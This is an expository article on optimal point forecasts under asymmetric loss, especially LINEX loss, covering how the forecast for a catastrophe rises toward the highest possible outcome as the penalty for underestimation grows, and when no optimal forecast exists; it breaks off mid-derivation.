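# Optimal forecasts when the penalty for underestimating a catastrophe grows without limit

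## Loss functions and the forecast that minimises expected loss

A point forecast is a single number announced for an unknown quantity, such as next year's inflation or the height of a coming flood. The forecaster usually believes that many outcomes are possible, some more likely than others, and so needs a rule for choosing one number. In statistical decision theory, which deals with choices under uncertainty, the forecaster assigns a penalty to every possible error and announces the number with the lowest average penalty. If the penalty for guessing too low is much larger than the penalty for guessing too high, that number will generally be above the value the forecaster expects. How far above depends on how unequal the two penalties are, and the inequality can be very large for a catastrophe.

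An engineer who designs a dam for flood defence must estimate the peak water level. If the estimate is too high, the owner pays for unneeded concrete, and if it is too low, water flows over the top. Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, similarly notes that overpredicting a river's crest after heavy rain may lead to an evacuation that residents later regard as a nuisance, while underpredicting it may lead to the loss of lives, livestock and crops. *Bayesian Estimation of Quantiles for the Purpose of Flood Prevention* (1998) compares several ways of costing such errors when choosing the height of a dyke, and favours one based on a benefit-cost analysis of raising it.

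The choice of loss function can change the decision. *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) tests four estimates of flood risk on 30 simulated yearly peak levels. The true probability of a flood was 0.013 and the safety threshold was 0.01. Three of the estimates lay between 0.004 and 0.009, so an engineer relying on them would have wrongly concluded that the risk was below the threshold. The fourth came from a rule that penalised underestimation more heavily than overestimation, and at 0.017 it was the only one above the threshold. It was no more accurate than the best of the others, since both were off by 0.004, but the unequal penalties had put its error on the safer side.

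### Report, outcome and loss

Write Y for the outcome and r for the report, the number that the forecaster announces. The report may differ from what the forecaster expects or believes. The error is

e = Y − r

so a positive error is an underprediction. A loss function gives the cost of each combination of report and outcome. Expected loss is the average of that cost over all possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability the forecaster assigns to it, and the optimal forecast is the report that makes expected loss smallest. Two forecasters with identical beliefs can therefore report different numbers without either making a mistake, if they face different costs.

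The most familiar loss function is squared error, e². Its expected value is E[(Y − r)²]. The derivative with respect to r is −2(E[Y] − r), which equals zero when r = E[Y], so the optimal forecast is the mean.

If the loss is the absolute error, the size of e without its sign, the forecast that minimises expected loss is the median instead. Raising the report by a centimetre adds a centimetre to the loss when the outcome lies below the report and removes a centimetre when it lies above. This lowers the expected loss as long as the outcome is more likely to lie above the report than below it, and stops doing so once half the probability is on each side.

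The same reasoning applies when the penalties are unequal. If each centimetre of underprediction is penalised three times as heavily as a centimetre of overprediction, raising the forecast reduces expected loss until the outcome has a one-in-four chance of exceeding it, so the optimal forecast is the 75th percentile. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) gives the general rule that the optimal percentile is the unit penalty for underprediction divided by the sum of the two unit penalties. Cressie applies it to the Australian floods of February 2022. The head of the country's insurance council had said that clean-up typically takes 97% of disaster spending and prevention 3%, so Cressie suggests the 97th percentile as a forecast of the river's crest. A split in spending does not measure the loss from an extra centimetre of error, but the example shows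 how a forecaster might begin to choose the penalties.

### LINEX loss

With linear costs the penalty ratio stays the same however large the error is. Often it should not: ten centimetres of water over a dam may do some damage, and two metres may destroy it. LINEX loss (short for linear-exponential) allows for this:

L(e) = b[exp(ae) − ae − 1], with a and b above 0

The loss grows roughly exponentially for large underpredictions but only roughly linearly for large overpredictions, where the exponential term shrinks towards zero. The asymmetry parameter a sets how unequal the two sides are, and b scales the whole loss. With a and b both equal to 1, the losses are as follows.

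| Size of error | Cost if underprediction | Cost if overprediction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.39 | 1.14 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 49.60 | 3.02 | 16.4 |

When ae is close to zero, the loss is approximately ba²e²/2, a multiple of squared error, so small overestimates and underestimates of the same size carry nearly the same penalty.

The economist Hal Varian introduced the LINEX loss function in *A Bayesian approach to real estate assessment* (1975), a chapter in a volume honouring the statistician Leonard J. Savage. He applied it to property tax assessment, according to Cain and Janssen's *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (1995). Arnold Zellner took up the function in 1986. According to Parsian's *On the Admissibility of an Estimator of a Normal Mean Vector* (1990), Zellner showed that under LINEX loss the ordinary sample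 mean is a poor estimate of the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, because shifting it by a fixed amount lowers the expected loss.

Sign conventions vary, so readers need to check the one used in each paper. This section follows Christoffersen and Diebold in defining e as outcome minus report, so that a positive a penalises underprediction more heavily. Many others define the error as report minus outcome, so that a positive a penalises overprediction more heavily. They include Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, Cressie, and *A bayesian wavelet shrinkage rule under LINEX loss function* (2023). Cain and Janssen keep outcome minus report but put a minus sign in the exponent, which has the same effect. Replacing a by −a converts these formulas to the form used here. Readers who are unsure of a paper's convention can check whether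 its loss grows exponentially as underprediction increases.

### Deriving the optimal forecast

Under LINEX loss the expected loss of a report r is

E[L] = b{E[exp(a(Y − r))] − a(E[Y] − r) − 1}

The report is a fixed number, so exp(−ar) comes out of the first expectation:

E[L] = b{exp(−ar) E[exp(aY)] − aE[Y] + ar − 1}

Differentiating with respect to r and setting the result to zero gives

b{−a exp(−ar) E[exp(aY)] + a} = 0

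Dividing by ab and rearranging leaves exp(ar) = E[exp(aY)]. Taking logarithms then yields the optimal forecast:

r = (1/a) log E[exp(aY)]

The second derivative, ba² exp(−ar) E[exp(aY)], is positive, so this is a minimum. The derivation assumes that E[exp(aY)] is finite, which some distributions violate.

The formula averages exp(aY) over the possible outcomes and then converts the average back to the original units. High outcomes count for more in that average than in an ordinary one, so the result exceeds the mean whenever Y is uncertain, and it rises with a.

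Suppose a river will crest at 4 metres with probability 0.9 and at 8 metres with probability 0.1. The mean is 4.4 metres and the median is 4. With a equal to 1 per metre, E[exp(aY)] is 0.9 × 54.6 + 0.1 × 2,981, or about 347, and the logarithm of 347 is 5.85, so the optimal forecast is 5.85 metres. The river cannot crest at that level in this example, but the forecast is a compromise between being too high if the crest is 4 metres and too low if it is 8.

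For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², E[exp(aY)] equals exp(aμ + a²σ²/2), and the formula simplifies to

r = μ + aσ²/2

The optimal forecast is the mean plus a times half the variance. If the expected crest is 5 metres, the standard deviation is 1 metre and a is again 1 per metre, the optimal forecast is 5.5 metres. With a standard deviation of 2 metres, it is 7 metres. Christoffersen and Diebold warn that the margin added to the mean has to change when uncertainty changes over time, and that a forecaster who always adds the margin suited to average conditions can do worse in calm periods than one who adds nothing.

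Cressie uses an approximation of the same form to choose a. The 97th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.88 standard deviations above the mean. Setting the LINEX margin, aσ²/2, equal to 1.88σ gives a = 3.76/σ.

When penalties are unequal, an optimal forecast is therefore deliberately wrong on average. Zellner used this to criticise a common test in economics, which treated any persistent average error as evidence that forecasters were irrational. When the outcome is normally distributed, the average error of an optimal forecast under LINEX loss is −aσ²/2, so someone who assumed that forecasters were minimising that loss could estimate a from their past errors. Zellner considered a record compiled by the economist Victor Zarnowitz, in which almost all forecasters underestimated inflation and most overestimated real growth. Unequal penalties, irrationality or an unusual period would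 each explain this pattern, and Zellner conceded that past errors alone could not distinguish between them.

### Why the size of the stakes does not matter by itself

Dividing both sides by ab removed the multiplier b from the derivation. The river example shows why b cancels. The table gives the expected loss of four reports when b is 1 and when b is 1,000.

| Report | Loss if crest is 4 m (b = 1) | Loss if crest is 8 m (b = 1) | Expected loss, b = 1 | Expected loss, b = 1,000 |
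|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 m (median) | 0 | 49.60 | 4.96 | 4,960 |
| 4.40 m (mean) | 0.07 | 32.00 | 3.26 | 3,263 |
| 5.85 m (optimal) | 1.01 | 5.43 | 1.45 | 1,450 |
| 8.00 m (highest) | 3.02 | 0 | 2.72 | 2,716 |

Every expected loss is a thousand times larger in the last column, but 5.85 metres is still the best forecast. The same holds for any loss function, not only LINEX, because multiplying the function by a positive constant multiplies all its expected losses by that constant and leaves their order unchanged. In *Linex and double-linex regression for parameter estimation and forecasting*, Tsionas therefore treats the multiplier as a scale parameter that a researcher can set to 1.

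For a study of house prices, Cain and Janssen questioned an estate agent at length about the costs of valuing a house wrongly and fitted a LINEX function to the answers. The fitted b was 258,500 and a was 0.0000212 per dollar, with overvaluation the more costly mistake. Their regression on 133 sales had a residual standard deviation of about 8,500 dollars. On those figures the agent should value a house roughly 770 dollars below its expected price, however large b is.

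High stakes alone therefore do not justify a higher forecast. If costs are linear and underprediction costs three times as much as overprediction per unit of error, the optimal forecast is the 75th percentile. If a bigger project doubles both the cost of building too high and the cost of building too low, the forecast does not change. If the town behind the dyke doubles in size while concrete costs the same, the ratio becomes six to one and the forecast rises to about the 86th percentile. People who appeal to high stakes often have the second situation in mind, and their argument can then be sound, but they also need to state the cost of overprediction because the argument depends on the ratio.

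Damage that would occur regardless of the forecast also does not affect which forecast is optimal, provided its expected value is finite, because it adds the same amount to the expected loss of every forecast. In a flood, for example, only the damage that a better forecast would have averted is relevant to the comparison.

Severity can also matter if the loss function weights errors by outcome. Cressie considers such functions, in which an error about a severe flood counts for more than an equal error about a mild one. Under squared error, the optimal forecast is then the mean calculated with more probability on severe outcomes. If errors count ten times as much when the river crests at 8 metres, but no more than before otherwise, the optimal forecast in the example rises from 4.4 to about 6.1 metres. This happens even though overpredicting and underpredicting a given crest by the same amount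 are penalised equally.

### Proper scoring rules

Some forecasts are probabilities, such as a 10% chance that a dam will fail this year. A scoring rule for such forecasts is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Squared error is an example. Let the outcome be 1 if the dam fails and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability of failure the forecaster believes. The expected loss of reporting q is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest at q = p. LINEX loss is not proper. With a = 1, a forecaster who believes the chance of failure is 10% minimises expected loss by reporting about 16%.

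## Calculating the optimal forecast as the penalty grows

A forecaster who believes that a dam has a 10% chance of failing reports about 16% under LINEX loss when the asymmetry parameter a is 1. With the same belief, the forecaster reports 77% when a is 10 and 98% when a is 100. The optimal forecast is r = (1/a) log E[exp(aY)], which approaches 100% as a grows.

### The forecast rises to the highest possible outcome

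The highest possible outcome, or essential supremum, is the smallest number that the outcome exceeds with probability zero. If a river will crest at either 4 or 8 metres, the highest possible outcome is 8 metres, even if that crest is very unlikely. As a grows, the optimal forecast under LINEX loss rises steadily towards this number. The proof assumes only that E[exp(aY)] is finite for every a.

To see that the forecast rises, take any k above 1 and compare the forecast at a with the forecast at the larger value ka. The function x^k is convex, which means that its graph curves upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, so

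E[exp(kaY)] ≥ (E[exp(aY)])^k

Taking logarithms and dividing by ka gives

(1/ka) log E[exp(kaY)] ≥ (1/a) log E[exp(aY)]

The left side is the forecast at ka, and the right side is the forecast at a. They are equal only if the forecaster is certain of the outcome.

To find the limit, let m be the highest possible outcome. The outcome exceeds m with probability zero, so E[exp(aY)] is at most exp(am) and the forecast is at most m. For a lower bound, pick any level c below m and let q be the probability that the outcome is at least c. This probability is positive, because otherwise m would not be the highest possible outcome. Outcomes of c or more contribute at least q exp(ac) to the average, so

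c − (1/a) log(1/q) ≤ r ≤ m

As a grows, (1/a) log(1/q) shrinks to zero, and in the limit the forecast is at least c. This holds for every c below m, so the forecast converges to m.

The probability q enters the lower bound only through a logarithm divided by a, so large differences in probability have small effects once a is large. If the river has a one-in-ten chance of cresting at 8 metres and otherwise crests at 4, the optimal forecast is 5.85 metres at a = 1, 7.77 metres at a = 10 and 7.98 metres at a = 100. If the chance of the higher crest is one in a million, the forecasts are 4.00, 6.62 and 7.86 metres. At a = 100, making the higher crest a hundred thousand times less likely lowers the forecast by about 12 centimetres.

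Researchers in mathematical finance call the same formula the entropic risk measure and use it to measure an investment's risk. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) notes that the measure increases with its parameter when costs build up in a Markov chain, a process that moves randomly between a set of states. In *Finding equilibria* (2025), Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini prove the limit theorem while studying games whose players differ in their attitude to risk. Their parameter has the opposite sign to a, and their statement of the upper limit misprints "optimistic" as "pessimistic".

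Brice and colleagues illustrate the measure with a choice between a guaranteed dollar and a lottery ticket that pays $40 with probability one in forty. Both are worth one dollar on average. Under the LINEX formula, the ticket is worth about $8.50 when a is 0.1 and about $36 when a is 1. As a grows without limit, the value approaches $40, even if the chance of winning is one in a billion.

Brice and colleagues consider it an advantage for their purposes that the limiting rule does not depend on the exact probabilities. An engineer who must exclude every possible failure of a safety-critical system can apply the rule without knowing how likely each failure is. But people usually ask for a forecast because they want to know how likely or how large something is.

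A normal distribution has no highest possible outcome, so the lower bound applies to every c, however large, and the forecast eventually passes any level as a grows. The optimal forecast in the normal case is r = μ + aσ²/2, which rises linearly with a. If the expected crest is 5 metres and the standard deviation is 1 metre, the optimal forecast is 10 metres at a = 10 and 55 metres at a = 100. Under the forecaster's own beliefs, the chance of a crest above 10 metres is about one in 3.5 million, and the chance of one above 55 metres is about 10^−545. Hydrologists use the normal curve because it fits ordinary variation reasonably well, but they have no evidence about its shape that far out, so the 55-metre forecast comes from a convenient mathematical assumption rather than from knowledge of the river.

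### A catastrophe that either happens or does not

Many forecasts of catastrophe concern a single event. Let Y be 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability that the forecaster assigns to it. Then E[exp(aY)] is 1 − p + p exp(a), and the optimal forecast is

r = (1/a) log(1 − p + p exp(a))

The highest possible outcome is 1, provided that p is above zero. The table shows how quickly the forecast approaches it.

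| a | Optimal forecast if p = 1% | Optimal forecast if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.159 |
| 10 | 0.540 | 0.770 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.977 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

When a is large, p exp(a) is much bigger than 1 − p, and dropping the smaller term leaves a simple approximation:

r ≈ 1 − (1/a) log(1/p)

For p = 1%, log(1/p) is 4.6, so the forecast falls short of 1 by about 4.6/a. This approximation is accurate to about three decimal places at a = 10. At a = 1 it gives a forecast of −3.6, which is useless, because the approximation applies only when a is well above log(1/p).

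The same condition implies that, for any fixed a, a forecaster who thinks the catastrophe unlikely enough still reports a number close to zero. The forecast starts to move away from zero when p is around exp(−a). At a = 100, a forecaster who believes that p is 10^−50 reports about 3 × 10^−9. A forecaster who believes that p is 10^−20 reports 0.54, the same number that someone with p = 1% reports at a = 10. As a grows, the forecast approaches 1 for every positive p, but when p is smaller, a must be larger for the forecast to get close to 1.

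Coding the catastrophe as 1 makes its size the unit of outcome. The parameter a measures asymmetry per unit, so if outcomes are measured in other units, the effect of a depends on a multiplied by the size of the catastrophe. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening, the forecast is a number of deaths, and a is 0.01 per death. If the accident would kill 100 people, the optimal forecast is 1.7 deaths. If it would kill 1,000, the forecast is 540, and if it would kill 10,000, the forecast is about 9,540. The expected numbers of deaths are 1, 10 and 100. Multiplying the whole LINEX loss function by a constant doesn't change the optimal forecast, but a larger catastrophe brings the forecast proportionally closer to its limit if a per death stays the same.

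### How unequal the costs have to be

The parameter a has no obvious meaning to someone who has to set a penalty. For a yes-or-no event, a more natural measure is the cost ratio R, which is the cost of reporting 0 when the catastrophe happens divided by the cost of reporting 1 when it does not. The errors in these two cases are 1 and −1. Putting them into the LINEX formula, where b cancels, gives

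R = (exp(a) − a − 1) / (exp(−a) + a − 1)

The ratio is about 2 at a = 1, about 2,400 at a = 10, about 3 × 10^41 at a = 100 and about 2 × 10^431 at a = 1,000.

It is easy to imagine a ratio in the thousands, since an unnecessary evacuation might cost a town a million dollars and a flood that catches everyone at home might cost several billion. Nothing in ordinary experience corresponds to a ratio of 3 × 10^41. If a false alarm cost one cent, a missed catastrophe would have to cost about 3 × 10^25 times the world's annual economic output (roughly 100 trillion dollars). At this ratio, a forecaster who believes that p is 1% still reports 0.954.

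Under LINEX loss, the optimal forecast approaches 1 slowly, because the gap between them is proportional to 1/a and a grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the cost ratio R. Halving the gap means doubling a, which more than squares R. So with a realistic cost ratio, a forecaster will not report a number very close to 1 unless the catastrophe is already likely. The report can still be far from the forecaster's belief. At a cost ratio of 2,400, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% reports 54%.

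### Other loss functions approach the limit faster

*Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (2025) lists LINEX alongside two common alternatives that can also penalise underprediction more heavily. Asymmetric absolute error applies a fixed penalty per unit of error on each side, which leads to the percentile forecasts described earlier. Asymmetric squared error multiplies the squared error by a larger number for underprediction than for overprediction. For a continuous outcome, the optimal forecast under asymmetric squared error is an expectile, a weighted average in which outcomes above the forecast count for more than outcomes below it, as *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) explains in a study of call centres.

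For a yes-or-no event the calculation under asymmetric squared error is short. Underprediction costs R times the squared error and overprediction costs the squared error, so the expected loss is

Rp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = Rp / (Rp + 1 − p)

This formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. It multiplies the forecaster's odds of catastrophe by R and converts the result back into a probability. With p = 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. If R = 1,000, they rise to 1,000 to 99, and the forecast is 0.91.

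Under asymmetric absolute error, the expected loss is Rp(1 − r) + (1 − p)r. This is a straight line in r, so the optimal forecast is 1 if Rp is greater than 1 − p and 0 if it is smaller. If the two are equal, every forecast between 0 and 1 is equally good. For p = 1%, the optimal forecast switches from 0 to 1 as R passes 99.

The next table compares the three loss functions at the same cost ratios for a catastrophe with a probability of 1%.

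| Cost ratio R | Value of a giving this ratio | LINEX | Asymmetric squared error | Asymmetric absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 0.294 | 0.503 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 0.489 | 0.910 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.6 | 0.722 | 0.9999 | 1 |

With LINEX loss, the penalty ratio would have to be about 3 × 10^20 to give the forecast of 0.91 that asymmetric squared error gives at a ratio of 1,000. This is because LINEX penalties are very unequal only for large errors. At a = 9, the penalty for an underprediction of 1 is about 1,000 times the penalty for an overprediction of 1. For errors of a half the ratio is about 24, and for errors of a tenth it is less than 2. Once the forecast is halfway to 1, raising it further only reduces underpredictions of a half or less, which LINEX penalises much less unequally. Under asymmetric squared error the ratio is 1,000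 for errors of every size, so there is still a strong reason to raise the forecast.

The call-centre study uses a more general loss function that includes both alternatives. The loss is the size of the error raised to a power k, with a larger multiplier for underprediction. If k is above 1, minimising the expected loss for a yes-or-no event gives

r/(1 − r) = [Rp/(1 − p)]^(1/(k − 1))

At k = 2, this is the formula for asymmetric squared error. With p = 1% and R = 1,000, the optimal forecast is 0.99 if k is 1.5 and 0.76 if k is 3. A larger k penalizes large errors more steeply, which keeps the optimal forecast further from 0 and 1. A forecast close to 1, for example, would be badly wrong if the catastrophe did not happen.

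This ordering depends on the outcome being 0 or 1. When errors can be much larger, LINEX can produce the more extreme forecast. The earlier river crest was normally distributed with a mean of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre. If a is 10 per metre, LINEX penalises a one-metre underprediction about 2,400 times as heavily as a one-metre overprediction, and the optimal forecast is 10 metres. With the same ratio, asymmetric absolute error gives a percentile of about 8.3 metres, by the formula in Christoffersen and Diebold. The LINEX ratio keeps growing for errors of two metres or more, which are still possible under a normal distribution.

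The limit also appears in the measurement of financial risk. *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (van Beesten, 2024) uses conditional value at risk as a scale for comparing other risk measures. Conditional value at risk at level α is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases. At α = 0 it is the mean, and as α approaches 1 it tends to the highest possible outcome, which van Beesten describes as arguably the most risk-averse choice. For a catastrophe with p = 1%, it equals 0.1 at α = 0.9 and reaches 1 at α = 0.99, where the worst 1% of cases are all catastrophes.

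A forecaster could also ignore probabilities from the start and choose the report with the smallest possible maximum loss. Cressie rejects this minimax rule because it is blind to uncertainty about the outcome. For a yes-or-no event under LINEX loss, the rule makes the loss the same whether or not the catastrophe happens, and the resulting report is

r = (1/a) log((exp(a) − 1)/a)

The minimax report is 0.770 at a = 10, 0.954 at a = 100 and 0.993 at a = 1,000, whatever the value of p. At a = 1,000, a forecaster who minimises expected loss with p = 1% reports 0.995, which is more extreme. Using a probability in the calculation therefore does not always make the forecast more moderate.

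### How strongly the forecast responds to the probability

If better evidence raises p from 1% to 2%, a forecaster who reports beliefs directly raises the report by one percentage point. Under LINEX loss the change can be much larger or much smaller. The slope of the optimal forecast, meaning its rate of change as p changes, is

dr/dp = (exp(a) − 1) / (a[1 − p + p exp(a)])

A slope of 1 means that the report changes by as much as the belief. The table gives the slope at two probabilities. It also gives the difference between the reports of two forecasters, one who believes that p is 1% and one who believes it is 10%, so their beliefs differ by 0.09.

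| a | Slope at p = 1% | Slope at p = 10% | Distance between the two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.142 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.230 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

Increasing the asymmetry a first magnifies the effect of differences in belief on forecasts, then nearly eliminates it. At p = 1%, the slope peaks at about 13.4, when a is about 6.3. With that a, two forecasters who believe that p is 1% and 2%, respectively, report about 0.30 and 0.39, so a one-percentage-point difference in belief becomes a difference of almost ten points in their reports. At a = 1,000, they report 0.9954 and 0.9961.

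The optimal forecast is most sensitive to p when the penalty ratio R equals (1 − p)/p, the odds against the catastrophe. For p = 1%, that ratio is 99. Reporting 0 and reporting 1 then have the same expected penalty, so a small change in p can change which is better. The result also holds for asymmetric squared error, where the slope is R/(Rp + 1 − p)² and reaches about 25 at R = 99. Asymmetric absolute error is the extreme case, because its optimal forecast jumps from 0 to 1 at this ratio and does not respond to p anywhere else.

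Readers who don't know the loss function can't reliably tell from two published forecasts how much the forecasters' beliefs differ. If the cost ratio is close to the odds against the event, forecasters who disagree only modestly about the evidence can report very different numbers. With a far larger ratio, forecasters can report similar numbers even when they disagree about p by a factor of ten.

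When a is large, the slope at a given p is approximately 1/(ap), so the forecasts for two probabilities p₁ and p₂ differ by approximately (1/a) log(p₂/p₁). This difference depends on the ratio of the probabilities, not on the number of percentage points between them. Moving from one in a million to two in a million therefore raises the forecast by about as much as moving from 10% to 20%.

### The forecast as a calculation with distorted beliefs

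Another way to understand the limit is to treat the LINEX forecaster as someone who considers alternative beliefs about the outcome. Let P be the forecaster's actual beliefs and Q any alternative set of probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far Q departs from P:

KL(Q, P) = E_Q[log(Q(Y)/P(Y))]

Here E_Q is the average under Q. The divergence is zero if Q and P are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if an event has positive probability under Q but zero probability under P. For a yes-or-no event with probability p under P and q under Q, the divergence is q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

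The optimal LINEX forecast is the largest value, over all alternative beliefs Q, of

E_Q[Y] − KL(Q, P)/a

An alternative belief's score rises with the expected outcome under that belief and falls as the belief departs further from P. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) gives the general result, called the Donsker–Varadhan formula, and *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) gives the version for financial gains, where low values are the bad outcomes.

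The proof uses a particular alternative called the exponentially tilted belief, written Q*. It multiplies the probability of each outcome y by exp(ay) and then divides by E[exp(aY)] so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition into the divergence gives, for every Q,

E_Q[Y] − KL(Q, P)/a = r − KL(Q, Q*)/a

The last term cannot be negative, so no alternative belief scores above r, and Q* itself scores exactly r.

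For the yes-or-no event, tilting multiplies the odds of catastrophe by exp(a). With p = 1% and a = 10, the odds rise from 1:99 to about 222:1, and the tilted probability is 99.6%. The table compares this alternative with others.

| Probability of catastrophe under Q | KL(Q, P) | Price, KL(Q, P)/10 | Probability minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 0.161 | 0.339 |
| 90% | 3.82 | 0.382 | 0.518 |
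| 99.6% | 4.56 | 0.456 | 0.540 |
| 100% | 4.61 | 0.461 | 0.539 |

The forecast with the best score is 0.540, which matches the optimal forecast in the earlier table. It lies between the forecaster's actual belief of 1% and the tilted belief of 99.6%. Christoffersen and Diebold point to a similar pattern in economic models of risk-sensitive behaviour, where people make predictions from distorted probabilities. A LINEX forecast differs from the average under the tilted belief, however, because a term is subtracted for how far the tilted belief departs from the actual one. A forecaster minimizing squared error would report the tilted probability itself if errors counted exp(a) times as much when the catastrophe happened. This is one of the outcome-weighted loss functions that Cressie considers.

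Föllmer and Knispel's interpretation in *Convex Risk Measures* makes this procedure look more reasonable. They treat the alternatives as plausible models, and the penalty on each reflects how seriously an analyst takes it. The calculation then finds the worst case after allowing for those penalties, much like a stress test at a bank. On this reading, a forecaster with a small a trusts P and gives little weight to alternatives that differ much from it. A larger a can be sensible if P comes from a doubtful model. A forecaster with a very large a will consider almost any alternative, however badly it fits the evidence behind P.

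The forecast rises with a because each alternative's score is its expected outcome minus a term equal to its divergence from P divided by a. Increasing a shrinks that term and leaves the expected outcome unchanged, so the best score can only go up. For the yes-or-no event, the divergence of certain catastrophe from P is log(1/p), which is 4.6 when p is 1%. Dividing this by a and subtracting it from an outcome of 1 gives 1 − (1/a) log(1/p), the approximation for large a.

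With a normal distribution, tilting moves the whole curve up by aσ² without changing its width. If the expected crest is 5 metres, the standard deviation is 1 metre and a is 10, the tilted belief has a mean of 15 metres. Subtracting 1/a times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the tilted belief from P, which is 5 metres here, gives the forecast of 10 metres. The curve moves up without limit as a grows, because P has positive density at every height.

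If P assigns an outcome zero probability, tilting leaves that probability at zero, because zero times exp(ay) is zero. A forecaster who thinks a catastrophe is impossible therefore reports 0 at every value of a. If the forecaster comes to believe that the probability is 10^−30, the limit of the report jumps from 0 to 1. Later evidence that raises the probability from 10^−30 to one half does not change the limit.

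## Checking whether an optimal forecast exists

The optimal LINEX forecast, r = (1/a) log E[exp(aY)], exists only if E[exp(aY)] is finite. It is finite for every a when the outcome has an upper limit, as with a yes-or-no catastrophe or a river that can crest only at 4 or 8 metres. But forecasters of deaths, damage or flood levels often use distributions with no upper limit, and then they have to check that E[exp(aY)] is finite.

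As y rises, exp(ay) grows and the probability of an outcome above y shrinks. The test depends on which of the two changes faster. Outcomes above y contribute at least

exp(ay) P(Y > y)

to the average, because exp(aY) is larger than exp(ay) for each of them. If this product grows without limit as y rises, E[exp(aY)] is infinite and no optimal forecast exists.

### Which distributions pass

Suppose the height by which a river overtops its banks has an exponential distribution with rate λ per metre. The mean is 1/λ, and the probability of exceeding y is exp(−λy). If a is below λ, the expectation is λ/(λ − a) and the optimal forecast is

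r = −(1/a) log(1 − a/λ)

If a is at least λ, the expectation is infinite, so λ is the critical value of a. The table gives the forecasts for a mean of 1 metre, so the critical value there is 1 per metre.

| a per metre | Optimal forecast (metres) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 2.56 |
| 0.99 | 4.65 |
| 0.999999 | 13.8 |
| 1 or more | none |

The forecast grows without limit as a approaches 1, but so slowly that it is still only 13.8 metres when a is one millionth below that critical value. With some other distributions, the forecast stays finite even at the critical value, so its size gives the forecaster no warning. With an inverse Gaussian distribution, which engineers use for times to failure, the forecast rises to twice the mean at the critical value and does not exist for any larger a.

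The tail of a normal distribution falls faster than any exponential, so a normal outcome with known variance passes at every a. A Pareto distribution, whose tail falls as a power of the outcome, fails at every a above 0. For example, if the chance of exceeding y metres is 1/y³ for y above 1, the distribution fails even when a is 0.1 per metre.

| y (metres) | Chance of exceeding y | exp(0.1y) | Product |
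|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 22,000 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 2.7 × 10^43 | 2.7 × 10^34 |

If a is smaller, the exponential still outgrows the tail's decline, but at a larger outcome. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome is normal, fails in the same way, although its tail falls faster than any power. Both distributions have heavy tails, meaning that E[exp(aY)] is infinite for every a above 0. The economist Martin Weitzman uses the same definition in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), but calls these tails "fat".

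No optimal forecast exists here because the distribution has a heavy tail and the penalty is exponential. Under asymmetric absolute error, the optimal forecast is a percentile, and every distribution has percentiles. If underprediction is penalised 2,400 times as much per metre as overprediction, the optimal forecast for this river's Pareto distribution is 13.4 metres.

If there is even a very small probability of a heavy tail, no optimal forecast exists. Suppose a hydrologist is almost certain that a normal distribution describes the river but gives a one-in-a-trillion chance to the Pareto distribution. Then E[exp(aY)] is a weighted average of a finite number and an infinite one, so it is infinite. If the alternative is an exponential distribution, the forecast exists only when a is less than that distribution's rate, however small a chance the hydrologist gives that distribution.

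### What a failed test means

The expected LINEX loss of a report r contains the term exp(−ar) E[exp(aY)]. If E[exp(aY)] is infinite, so is this term, because exp(−ar) is positive for every finite r. Reports of 5 metres and 5,000 metres then both have infinite expected loss, so expected loss cannot be used to rank them.

When every finite report has infinite expected loss, the minimisation problem has no solution and gives no reason to choose a high number over a low one. Software that evaluates the formula may still return "infinity", but nobody can report infinity, and the output is not advice to report the largest possible number or build the highest dam.

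A forecaster could still try to rank two reports by taking the difference between their losses for each outcome and averaging the differences. The higher report then always comes out better, by an infinite margin. But for every report there is a higher one, so there is still no best report.

### A normal forecast with an estimated variance

The normal distribution passes the test if the forecaster knows its variance. In practice the forecaster estimates the variance from past observations, and a distribution that allows for the uncertainty in that estimate fails the test.

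Suppose a hydrologist knows that a river's average crest μ is 5 metres but has to estimate the standard deviation σ from n years of records. Bayesian statisticians often use a prior density proportional to 1/σ, which treats a standard deviation between 1 and 2 metres as being as likely as one between 10 and 20. If σ were known, E[exp(aY)] would be exp(aμ + a²σ²/2), as before. Since it isn't, the hydrologist has to average this expression over the possible values of σ, weighted by their probability given the records. Under this prior, the probability that σ² exceeds v falls roughly as v^(−n/2) when v is large. More years of records make it fall faster, but exp(a²v/2) eventually outgrows any power of v, so the average is infinite for any finite n.

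The distribution of the next crest is no longer normal. With S² as the average squared deviation from μ in the records, its density is proportional to

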